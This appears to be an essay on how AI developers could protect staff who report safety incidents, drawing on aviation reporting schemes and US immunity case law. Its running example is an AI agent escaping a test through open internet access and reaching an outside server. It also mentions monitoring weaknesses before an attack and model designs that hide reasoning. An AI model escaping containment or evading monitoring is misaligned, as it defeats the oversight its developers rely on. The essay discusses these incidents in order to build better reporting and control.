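There is also some evidence that operations in Denmark became safer. The reports drew attention to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002 and found that the problem mainly involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. Total reporting stayed roughly steady, so a general decline in reporting does not explain the fall. But 2003 may have been an unusually bad year, and the figures are not adjusted for changes in the amount of leisure flying. At most, the evidence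 shows that the reports helped the authority find a problem that then became less common.

### Who loses protection in Denmark

A Danish air traffic controller must report within 72 hours to receive immunity. The immunity does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage, gross negligence or negligence due to drugs or alcohol, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an article by Naviair's head of incident investigation. Anyone who breaks the reporter's confidentiality commits an offence, and few corporate policies put a comparable personal risk on the people who handle reports.

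The immunity covers more than the reporter's own statements. If a pilot reports an incident that a controller caused, the pilot's report will not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports it too. In practice this is close to transactional immunity for ordinary mistakes. Someone who knows that a pilot is about to report them has a good reason to report at once. Denmark loses little from that, because it wants both accounts and still excludes serious misconduct from the immunity.

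Investigators at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, give a reporter's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence. If competence is the problem, the employer can retrain controllers, limit the positions they work or remove their certification, but only for safety and not as punishment. An AI developer faces the same issue in deciding whether to take an engineer off agent work after she files a report. The Danish approach is sensible, but an employee who loses her certification may still feel punished. A developer could make it clearer that reassignment is a precaution by keeping the engineer's pay the same and setting out in advance what training would let her return.

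The investigator quoted by SKYbrary thinks gross negligence and substance abuse are extremely rare in aviation incidents. If he is right, few people escape punishment for serious misconduct. But he was judging cases that investigators knew about. Denmark's published statistics count occurrences, not reporters who would otherwise have faced a penalty.

### Europe's exclusions for serious misconduct

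The EU adopted confidential, non-punitive reporting for all its members in 2003 and replaced those rules in 2014 with *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*. Its main protections are in Article 16. The UK kept nearly the same text, titled *Protection of the information source*, when it left the EU.

Under Article 16, a regulator may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent infringement that it knows about only from a report. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use information from a report against the reporter or anyone the report mentions. Employers may not penalise these people in other ways based on what the reporter wrote. The limit on regulators' proceedings does not affect criminal law, though national governments can add protection there.

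Protecting the people a report mentions stops a team lead from using the scheme to shift blame. If he told the engineer to leave internet access on and then reported it first, the company could not use his report against either of them.

All these protections are lost in cases of wilful misconduct. They are also lost when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and profoundly fails to take the care that the circumstances plainly required. This second exclusion applies only if the behaviour caused foreseeable damage to a person or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety. An ordinary careless mistake would not meet this test.

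"Wilful misconduct" is harder to apply. An engineer who knowingly leaves internet access on because she is in a hurry breaks a rule on purpose, but she does not intend the agent to connect to a stranger's server. She loses protection for one of the most informative parts of her report if the exclusion covers every deliberate breach, but she probably keeps it if the exclusion covers only people who intend harm or know it is likely.

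The table applies each scheme's terms to her run, on the assumption that no crime occurred.

| Question | US ASRS | Denmark | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could her report count against her? | No | No, unless she was grossly negligent | Only if an exclusion applies |
| Could she face a penalty based on a log that others had already found? | Yes, because the breach was deliberate | Probably not, if she reported within 72 hours | Yes |
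| Does the scheme limit her employer? | No | Yes | Yes |

Aviation specialists have long recognised the engineer's problem. GAIN Working Group E distinguishes rules that nobody may ever break from rules that managers enforce only after an accident and otherwise expect staff to break. It also quotes the psychologist Patrick Hudson, who attributed most violations to a desire to please. A company that rewards speed and then treats every shortcut as wilful misconduct punishes staff for doing what it encouraged. The reviewer should therefore check how many others skip the step before deciding whether the exclusion applies.

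ICAO's *Introduction to Just Culture*, a set of slides for a 2026 workshop, uses a more flexible test. It describes a culture that does not punish acts "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This fits people's sense of fairness, but it gives a frightened employee little help, because she would have to predict how someone else will judge her experience before she knows whether reporting is safe.

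Article 16 addresses part of this uncertainty by requiring each organisation to consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how it will apply the protection. Employees can also report breaches of the protection to an outside authority. An AI developer could copy both measures. Examples that staff helped write would be more useful to the engineer than another abstract definition of misconduct.

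### Airline programmes and disputes over discipline

The FAA's waiver binds only the FAA, so a pilot who avoids a licence suspension can still lose her job if the airline finds out about the mistake. US airlines deal with this through Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union agree in writing how to handle employees' reports. A committee with a representative from each party jointly decides on a response, such as extra training or a change of procedure.

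These programmes depend on employers not disciplining staff for what they report, and employers have not always shown that restraint. American Airlines' programme for its pilots lapsed in 2008, and other airlines' programmes lapsed around the same time, after unions and managers disagreed over when the company could discipline someone who had reported. The lapses showed that pilots considered freedom from discipline essential to the agreement, and that a regulator's promise not to punish them could not replace the employer's. They are not evidence that protection causes misconduct or that reporting improves safety.

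The disputes are a warning for AI developers. Airline unions could refuse to renew an agreement they no longer trusted, which put pressure on managers to negotiate. Most AI researchers have no union. If their employer started using their reports against them, each would have to decide alone whether to stop reporting, and managers might mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

Charter operators run similar programmes. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, fewer than in the year before. The foundation described the fall as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures were working, but it also planned to check that "reporting fatigue" was not a factor. That check is needed because the count would fall whether flying became safer or pilots grew tired of filing reports.

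The programmes separately track events that someone other than the reporter already knew about, for instance because a controller had warned the crew of a possible violation. According to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, these fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to below 30 in the four most recent quarters. This narrower figure is more persuasive because crews have good reason to report events that the authorities already know about, so reluctance to report is less likely to explain the fall. The fall could still reflect less flying, fewer participating operators or less attentive controllers.

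An AI developer could use the same method by finding breaches through random log audits and checking how many of them staff had already reported. If audits find fewer breaches and staff have reported a larger share of them, the company is probably becoming safer and more candid. If reports fall while audits find as many breaches as before, staff have stopped trusting the channel.

### Close calls on US railways

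NASA also operates the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration, the railway regulator. The regulator began it as a pilot in 2007 at sites belonging to Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. At first the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics received the reports and removed the names, and NASA took over this work some years later. Teams of union, management and regulator representatives reviewed the anonymized reports and recommended corrective action.

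Evaluators working for the regulator reported safety improvements, but the design makes it hard to tell whether protection from discipline caused them. Railways chose to take part, so their local managers may already have been more interested in safety than most. Freight traffic also fell sharply in the recession of 2008 and 2009, which would have reduced accidents anyway. Comparing a pilot site with the rest of the same railway would largely control for the recession, but not for local managers' interest in safety. The review teams also got unions and managers to solve problems together, which might have improved safety even without the protection.

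A drop in disciplinary cases at a site would be especially hard to interpret, because workers may have broken fewer rules or managers may have punished fewer breaches. A good evaluation would have to count breaches using a source that does not depend on reports or discipline, such as equipment data or unannounced inspections.

Most large freight railways stayed out of the programme for years, partly because they wanted to keep the power to discipline workers for some reported conduct. The results may therefore exclude the railways that discipline workers most strictly. Similarly, if only the most trusting AI developers adopt use immunity, their results will provide little evidence of how it would work at a company whose staff already fear management.

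### What hospitals can keep out of court

US law makes hospitals' error reports privileged instead of giving staff immunity. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can collect reports and analyses of errors for an outside patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records, so the patient can still use those to prove what happened. A court can release privileged material for a criminal case if it finds that the material contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

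The act protects the hospital from outsiders far more than it protects a nurse from the hospital. It bans an employer from punishing her for reporting, but it does not stop her manager from reading about her mistake in the report and disciplining her for it.

A similar privilege might make AI developers more willing to investigate themselves, because plaintiffs could not use the findings against them. It would do almost nothing for the engineer, and could make her position worse if the company became more willing to collect detailed confessions while keeping the right to act on them.

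In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that reviewers identified among a sample of Medicare patients. This does not show that the privilege failed, because it was new at the time and the inspector general was not testing it. Staff often had not recognised the events as something to report, which a promise of protection would not have changed.

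When only 14% of harm is reported, a rise in reports is weak evidence that harm has increased. A hospital whose reports double may be hurting twice as many patients, or its staff may be reporting 28% of the harm. To tell the difference, the hospital has to measure harm separately, for example by reviewing a random sample of patients' records.

In 2004, Denmark introduced a mandatory, non-punitive reporting scheme for hospitals that covers both harm to patients and near misses. Researchers who later studied how staff used the reports found shortcomings in learning and feedback, and an apparent tendency to focus on the individuals involved. Banning punishment does not seem to stop investigators from looking for someone to blame. If an AI developer's reviewer concludes only that an engineer was careless, the company will learn very little from the incident, even if it keeps its promise not to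 punish her.

### Anonymity at a small company

Much of the protection NASA offers comes from the number of people who report. In 2023 it received 408 reports per working day. At the typical rate for a corporate hotline, an AI developer with 2,000 staff would receive about 33 a year. If five developers of that size shared one recipient, it would receive about 165 a year, fewer than NASA received in half a working day.

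Removing the engineer's name would not hide her identity in such a small group. The reviewer could also delete the date, the agent and the destination, but then the engineers who need to close the route would not know where it was. A developer therefore has to rely more on limiting what the company may do with a report than on concealing who wrote it. In this respect, its scheme is closer to an airline's own programme than to NASA's.

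It could not easily destroy the original reports either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their internal channels with officers and directors every quarter, and a reviewer may need the engineer's exact words if the same problem returns. Keeping the originals makes it more important that only the independent reviewer holds the named copy.

### A promise without a regulator behind it

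Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA might otherwise punish them. Radar and controllers catch some violations, and the penalty waiver pilots get for reporting is valuable only because of that risk. If an AI developer rarely checked its logs, its staff would seldom be caught, so a similar waiver would give them little extra reason to report, however generous its terms.

The two aviation agencies also have different bosses. The FAA does not hold the reports it promises not to use, so it cannot quietly look at them. An AI developer owns the server that stores the engineer's report and is also the one that would punish her. Giving the report to an outside reviewer would recreate some of this separation, but only if the reviewer stored it on its own systems and the company had no right to demand it.

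No AI regulator licenses individual engineers, so no public body could offer them a waiver like the FAA's. Engineers mainly worry about losing their jobs, and only their employer can promise not to dismiss them. A law could make that promise binding, as the European aviation rules do for airlines.

AI developers would need much shorter reporting deadlines than aviation's. Ten days is reasonable when a pilot has briefly entered the wrong airspace, because the incident is over before the pilot writes the report, but an AI agent that has found a way onto the internet may still be running. A developer could require staff to raise the alarm as soon as they notice the problem and give them 72 hours to write the full account. The 72 hours should start when the engineer notices the problem, because she may have been asleep when the breach happened.

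### Sharing lessons that contain trade secrets

The TWA crew died because another airline had not shared a lesson it had learned. AI developers have the same problem, since a route that one company's agents use to escape a test may also exist at its competitors. But while an airline gives away nothing valuable by telling others about a confusing landing approach, a developer that explains why its agent behaved badly could reveal how it trained the agent.

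The useful lessons from many slips don't include any secrets. For example, every developer could learn that engineers in a hurry leave internet access on, and that an automatic block works better than a manual step, without learning anything about the model involved. An outside recipient could publish such lessons once it had reports from several companies, so that readers could not tell where the incident happened.

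This would work much less well for the concerns Korbak and Balesni raised at OpenAI about possible new model designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. The hazard is the design itself, so a summary without it would leave out the warning. A shared scheme for AI developers would probably collect many procedural mistakes and few warnings of that kind, so its annual report could look reassuring even though the most important risks were known only inside the companies.

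### Slips and executive decisions

Aviation schemes mainly deal with people who made a mistake while trying to follow the rules. They may keep quiet because they fear prosecution for their own admissions. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, a paper on non-punitive reporting, adds that people may also fear looking unprofessional, or may have a message that those in authority do not want to hear.

Immunity does not make executives more willing to accept a warning they don't want to hear. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face had no violation to confess. If they had sent their warning to a recipient like NASA, it would have removed their names and passed the warning to the executives in charge of the monitoring, who had already rejected it.

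The FAA can order an airline to change a procedure even if the airline's managers disagree, though the Teterboro controller's plea suggests that this power does not guarantee action. An AI developer that wants its channel to handle executive decisions would have to create an equivalent power inside the company, such as a board committee that can delay a test while the reviewer examines a warning about it. The committee would need to know about each warning before the test starts, so the reviewer must be able to contact it directly, not through the executives.

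## Court rulings on immunised statements and the limits of a company's promise

NASA protects pilots by keeping their reports away from the agency that could punish them. When such separation fails, somebody has to decide which evidence is still usable. US courts have made these decisions in criminal cases for more than fifty years, and their rulings are the best record of the drawbacks immunity can have.

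### How use immunity became law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling people to incriminate themselves in a criminal case. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), state investigators had questioned police officers about fixing traffic tickets. They told each officer that he could refuse to incriminate himself but would lose his job if he did. The officers answered, and the state used their answers to convict them. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions because it regarded answers given under that threat as coerced.

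About a year and a half before that ruling, New York City had fired a police officer for refusing to waive his immunity. He won in *Gardner v. Broderick* (1968), where the U.S. Supreme Court restated the *Garrity* rule. A public employer can therefore demand answers from its staff, but it cannot make them agree that prosecutors may use those answers.

The Court still had to decide how much immunity a witness needs before the government can make her testify. In 1892 it had rejected a statute that barred only the use of the witness's own words, because prosecutors could still use her testimony to find other evidence. Congress responded with transactional immunity, which remained the usual federal form until 1970. That year Congress adopted a narrower law that bars the use of compelled testimony and anything derived from it, except in a prosecution for perjury, making a false statement or disobeying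 the order to testify.

In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a new immunity law by five votes to two. Witnesses jailed for refusing to testify had argued that the law gave them too little protection, because prosecutors might benefit from their testimony in subtle ways that nobody could later trace. The Court held that the law left a witness in substantially the same position as if she had stayed silent. To address the tracing problem, it required the government to prove that all its evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony.

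American lawyers often say "use immunity" to mean both use and derivative-use immunity. A developer that adopts the term should say whether it includes derivative use, because an engineer who looks the term up may expect more protection than the company intends to give.

### Oliver North's televised testimony

In July 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress for six days about secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress had given him *Kastigar* immunity, and networks broadcast his testimony live. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the same events, had warned Congress that immunity might make a prosecution impossible.

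As precautions, Walsh sealed evidence before North testified, documented how his office had found each witness, and kept his staff away from broadcasts of the testimony. In May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve counts.

In *United States v. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside North's convictions. It accepted that the prosecutors had not used his testimony to Congress, but the trial judge had not checked whether their witnesses had. Officials at the Justice Department and the CIA had watched North testify, read transcripts and prepared summaries for colleagues who were due to testify. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser who had testified to Congress before North, asked to appear again to respond to him, revised his account and later became an important prosecution witness.

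The D.C. Circuit held that a witness who refreshes or organises his memory with immunised testimony has used it, even if everything he says is true. The trial judge had thought it enough for witnesses to tell the truth from their own knowledge. The appeals court ordered a hearing to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution could save a witness's testimony by showing that he had never encountered North's immunised testimony, or that prosecutors had recorded the witness's evidence before he encountered it.

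The hearing lasted two days. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, McFarlane said that North's testimony had "colored" his own trial testimony. Walsh agreed to drop the remaining charges, and the case ended in September 1991. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the same appeals court reversed all five convictions of North's former superior, John Poindexter, for a similar reason.

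Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's case, thought the ruling made it virtually impossible to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity. The Office of Independent Counsel added that many of its witnesses were friendly to the defence. A friendly witness can damage a case by agreeing that the defendant's testimony influenced him, and a court has few ways to check whether it did.

Police forces have the same problem more often. In *Compelled Statements from Police Officers and Garrity Immunity*, Clymer (2001) points out that officers who don't want to testify against a colleague can claim that his compelled statement has tainted their testimony. He also objects that internal investigators decide whether to take such statements, so they can ruin a criminal case without the prosecutor's agreement. He would prefer police forces to threaten a milder penalty than dismissal when officers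 refuse to answer. Courts would then be less likely to treat the answers as compelled, and prosecutors could use them.

At an AI developer, an ordinary chat message could taint colleagues as witnesses. Suppose somebody posts the engineer's account of leaving internet access on, and her teammates read it before anyone interviews them. Even honest teammates may not be able to say what they would have remembered without it, and a loyal friend could exaggerate its effect to protect her.

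### The Nisour Square prosecution

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a private security company working for the US State Department, opened fire at Nisour Square in Baghdad. They killed 14 Iraqi civilians and wounded 20. State Department investigators interviewed all 19 guards on the team within hours. Two days later, the guards submitted sworn statements on a form stating that neither the statements nor evidence derived from them would be used in a criminal case against the person signing.

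The statements soon leaked. ABC News obtained all 19 and quoted from some, and the full statement of one guard, Paul Slough, later appeared online. Three other guards, on whom the prosecutors relied heavily, read the coverage. To limit the damage, the prosecutors took an edited version of the case to a second grand jury, which indicted five guards.

In December 2009 the trial judge dismissed the case. He found that the compelled statements had tainted the testimony of guards and Iraqi witnesses, one guard's journal, physical evidence from the square and the decision to charge two of the defendants. He wrote that the government had admitted that its investigators, prosecutors and key witnesses had seen, and "aggressively sought out", many of the statements.

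The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slough* (2011) revived the case against four of the five, and prosecutors remained free to charge the fifth, Nicholas Slatten, again. The appeals court accepted that some evidence might be tainted, but found that the judge had excluded too much:

- He had thrown out each witness's whole testimony, including details that appeared in none of the defendants' statements.
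- He had overlooked other sources for the same news reports, such as Blackwater's managers and guards who were not on trial.
- He had treated a journal as tainted because the news reports were one cause of its author writing it, without asking whether he would have written it anyway.
- He had assumed that taint in the case against one defendant spoiled the case against the others.

In 2014, after prosecutors had dropped the charges against the fifth man, a jury convicted Slatten of first-degree murder and Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and firearms offences. In *United States v. Slatten* (2017), which lists these verdicts, the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial for Slatten and new sentences for the other three. The jury at his retrial could not agree on a verdict, but another jury convicted him of murder in December 2018. On 22 December 2020 President Trump granted all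 four full pardons, according to the Justice Department's *Presidential Pardons*.

The pardons were unrelated to taint. Immunity did not prevent convictions in this case, but the dispute over the statements did a lot to delay the trial, which began almost seven years after the shootings.

The appeals court gave Slatten a new trial partly because jurors at the joint trial did not hear that a co-defendant had told investigators he fired the first shots. A protected statement can therefore matter to someone else's defence. If the engineer tells the reviewer that she left the access on and her teammate gets the blame, the reviewer should be able to clear the teammate without giving managers a confession to use against her.

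### How strict a company's test should be

The 2011 ruling sets a test that is easier for a developer to meet than the one *North* might suggest. The test aims to leave both sides where they would have been without the statement, so the government can still use evidence it would have obtained anyway. By that reasoning, a log that staff opened because of the engineer's report could still be used against her if the company proved that a routine audit would have found it a week later.

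A company could reasonably adopt this test, but only for audits it had scheduled before she reported. Otherwise it will be tempted to claim afterwards that somebody would have looked. Staff would also need to know about the rule in advance, because it weakens derivative-use immunity at a company that audits often.

Courts disagree about whether prosecutors may use an immunised statement in ways that produce no evidence, such as deciding whom to prosecute or planning a cross-examination. In a 1973 case that the D.C. Circuit discusses, a prosecutor read three volumes of a man's immunised testimony without knowing that it was immunised. The court that decided the case concluded that the prosecutor could not have wiped the testimony from his mind, and forbade all prosecutorial use. Other courts have objected that this rule would in effect give transactional immunity to anyone whose testimony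 a prosecutor had read.

This matters at work because managers make many decisions without formal evidence. A manager who has read the engineer's admission might start checking her expenses, or choose her when the company next cuts jobs. A promise that covers only evidence at a disciplinary hearing would not prevent either. The company should also forbid anyone to open a case against an employee or select them for redundancy because of a protected statement.

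Documents raise a similar problem. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed charges that prosecutors had built using papers the defendant had produced under immunity. The company should decide beforehand whether, if an engineer attaches old chat messages to her report, it can use copies already on its servers. Allowing this would be reasonable if staff find the messages without her help.

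### What a private promise can and cannot bind

Blackwater employed the guards, but government investigators took their statements, so the constitutional protection applied. That protection generally doesn't apply when a private company questions its own staff for its own purposes. The company can dismiss someone who refuses to answer, and prosecutors can use the answers if they obtain them.

A private company's promise would instead work as a contract. It would protect the engineer's job, which the Fifth Amendment does not. The D.C. Circuit, quoting an earlier Supreme Court ruling, says the constitutional privilege does not protect against civil liability, disgrace in the community or loss of employment.

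| Possible consequence | Public employee's compelled statement | Statement covered only by a private company's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Employer may use it | Employer may not use it |
| Criminal conviction | Prosecutors may not use it | Prosecutors may use it |
| Lawsuit by an injured person | The injured person may use it | The injured person may use it |

A company's promise therefore cannot ruin a prosecution the way Congress's grant of immunity to North did. This is a strong reply to the fear that a review channel would let criminals escape. At worst, the promise normally stops the company from disciplining someone, but the police can still investigate.

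The same limit makes the promise less attractive to someone in serious trouble. If the engineer's agent damaged another company's server, her employer cannot stop that company from suing or a regulator from investigating. Her employer can promise not to volunteer her statement, to warn her of a subpoena where the law allows, and to pay for a lawyer who represents her alone. It should explain these limits before the interview, since she may otherwise assume that "immunity" covers everything.

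The employee also needs a way to enforce the company's promise. A signed agreement would be safer than a line in a staff policy, especially if it names an outside arbitrator who can reinstate her or award compensation.

### When the government directs the interviews

A court can treat a company's interview of an employee as the government's own if the authorities directed the company's investigation. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), Gavin Black, a former Deutsche Bank trader, argued that the government was responsible for statements he had given to the bank's lawyers. They had interviewed him about the manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark, and the bank required employees to cooperate or risk dismissal. The judge agreed that the authorities had in effect handed their investigation to the bank and directed its work, so *Garrity* protected his statements.

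Black still lost the motion because the judge found that prosecutors had not used those statements against him. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2022 for a different reason, finding that the evidence did not prove the alleged fraud.

AI developers may face the same question, whether a company's interviews count as the government's, when officials want to know how an agent escaped. A request for facts is unlikely to have that effect. The risk rises if officials choose the witnesses, suggest questions and expect the company to dismiss anyone who refuses to answer. Prosecutors might then have to prove that their evidence was independent of interviews they never formally conducted. A developer should keep the safety reviewer out of any investigation that officials direct, and keep written records of who decided to hold each interview.

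Statements compelled by a foreign government can also taint an American case, which gives companies with offices abroad another reason to be careful. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a US appeals court reversed the convictions of two traders after a key prosecution witness had read statements that a British regulator had compelled the traders to make.

### Who controls legal privilege

Companies often ask lawyers to run internal investigations so that attorney-client privilege will keep the interviews confidential. The leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, had questioned employees about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the US tax authority demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. The Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees at any level tell company lawyers to help the company get legal advice. The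 privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so an investigator could still ask an employee what she did.

The company controls the attorney-client privilege that covers its lawyers' interviews with employees. Before an interview, a careful lawyer gives an "Upjohn warning", explaining that the lawyer represents the company and that the company may later disclose what the employee says. The company can give prosecutors an engineer's account without her consent, for example in return for better treatment. Privilege is therefore a poor substitute for use immunity, though an engineer could easily confuse the two if told that a conversation is "privileged".

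Privilege also conflicts with independence. A reviewer who investigates to make models safer and does not answer to the company's lawyers may be unable to claim it. The lawyers will object that the company is creating damaging documents its opponents can obtain. The company could reduce this risk by running a separate legal investigation and telling the reviewer to record facts without guessing at legal fault. It should accept some remaining risk, because a channel that reports only to company lawyers gives staff little reason to believe the reviewer is independent.

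### Internal statements in later lawsuits

Outsiders can often obtain internal statements. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company's promise of confidentiality does not create a legal privilege to withhold them. A judge may restrict who sees a statement or remove a name, but will usually care more about the statement's relevance than about what the company promised. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could test this if the state asks for reports that staff made through internal channels.

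The engineer's admission would probably harm her employer more than her, since people injured by an employee's work usually sue the company, which has more money. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statement about her work against her employer. Her statement "I knew the rule" could help show that the company tolerated shortcuts, especially if earlier reports had mentioned the same shortcut.

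A plaintiff could still obtain server logs and chat messages from a company that had no channel, so going without one may be less safe than company lawyers think. A company that discouraged reports would also look worse than one that acted on them. Federal rules stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, so the company need not fear that closing a route will look like an admission. The greatest legal danger is collecting warnings and ignoring them, which is a good reason to give the reviewer enough staff.

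A company that deletes a statement to obstruct an investigation it expects may commit a crime. NASA, by contrast, can return its identification strips under a routine it applies to every report. A developer could set a fixed retention period for all reports and suspend deletion as soon as it expects a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

### Reports that a company may not block

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000 over a form that it gave witnesses in internal investigations. The form warned that they could face discipline for discussing the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC acted on the wording alone, as it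 knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from reporting.

A review channel could easily repeat KBR's mistake, because it has good reasons to keep interviews confidential. It may ask witnesses not to discuss a case with colleagues, but it must make clear that they can talk to the SEC without asking permission or notifying the company. A developer should not require staff to report internally first, or withdraw immunity from those who go to the SEC. The rule covers only securities matters, which could include misleading investors about safety. A sensible company would make the same exception for every public authority, since few engineers can tell which law a safety problem might break.

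The Defend Trade Secrets Act also prevents a company from using a confidentiality agreement to remove the act's immunity for confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in agreements that cover confidential information. An employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who did not receive this notice.

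This immunity would protect an engineer who gives her own lawyer details of a model's architecture because she suspects her employer is breaking the law. It would not protect her if she gave them to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor her lawyer. The company would have to authorise that disclosure separately.

### Safeguards against shielding wrongdoers

Walsh kept his prosecutors away from North's testimony, but he could not keep his witnesses away from it. A developer should therefore separate the reviewer's team from the disciplinary team, and also withhold the statement from colleagues who may have to give evidence. This is harder at a small company, where only four people may understand the agent, but they can usually fix it from a technical summary without reading the statement. If the summary identifies the employee who made the statement, an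 outside investigator can handle discipline, and the company may have to drop a disciplinary case over a minor breach.

Sealing existing evidence protects the company from someone who reports in order to spoil that evidence. *North* shows that a list of witnesses and leads is not enough, because the court also wanted to know what each witness would have said before hearing the immunised testimony. Security staff who already suspect a breach should therefore copy the logs and record colleagues' accounts before the reviewer interviews the suspect. This must not delay an urgent warning. The engineer can say immediately that an agent is loose and which server it has reached, then give her full account once staff have sealed the evidence.

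A company could seal every log it owns and later claim that it already had all the evidence, which would leave employees with almost no protection from the immunity. To prevent this, the company should treat a log as prior evidence only if somebody had already examined it or scheduled a search that would cover it. An outside custodian could hold the sealed copy so that nobody can add to it later.

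Dated records help both sides prove where evidence came from. Walsh's office kept a file of occasions when its staff had accidentally encountered immunised testimony. A reviewer could record who opened a statement, when, and what they passed on, while the disciplinary team recorded the origin of each piece of evidence. Without the access record, an honest manager has no good way to show that he never read the statement. Keeping these records may create more paperwork and more documents for a plaintiff to request, but the access record needs only names, times and file numbers, and most of it can be automatic.

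If a dispute remains, the arbitrator can review the evidence item by item, and the company should have to prove that each item is usable. As in North's case, the standard can be that the company's account is more likely true than not. This review would be a burden, as it was for the courts, but a typical disciplinary case has far fewer witnesses than North's trial.

The protection should not cover lies to the reviewer, much as the federal immunity law allows prosecution for false statements. Staff may worry that a manager will call every mistake a lie, so the reviewer, not the manager, should decide whether an employee knowingly said something false about an important matter, after giving her a chance to correct it. The company could then use the statement to prove the lie, but not automatically to punish her for everything else in it. Otherwise, an employee who lied about the time of a test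 could be punished for an honest account of the breach.

An exclusion for deliberate harm is harder to justify from the rulings, because federal immunity has no exception for serious crimes that the testimony reveals. Without one, however, a company would have to keep employing someone who had admitted sabotaging a model. The exclusion should cover only people who meant to cause harm or knew it was practically certain.

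This exclusion may discourage a saboteur who regrets what he did from reporting it, and the usual objection is that such reports matter most. But saboteurs are probably less likely to report themselves than people who took shortcuts. A larger risk is that managers will stretch "deliberate" to cover any knowing breach. The company can prevent some of this by requiring the reviewer to approve any use of the exclusion.

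The reviewer may need to take someone off risky work even when the company cannot punish her. If the engineer admits that she often leaves internet access on, it would be reckless to let her run another agent the next morning. The company should explicitly allow this use of her statement, as Danish air traffic control does when a report raises doubts about competence.

She may reasonably suspect that the restriction is a disguised punishment. The company should keep her pay the same, give her a written safety reason and a review date, and restrict her no more than the danger requires. Someone who mishandled network settings may need a colleague to check her next ten tests, but that mistake is no reason to take her off research altogether.
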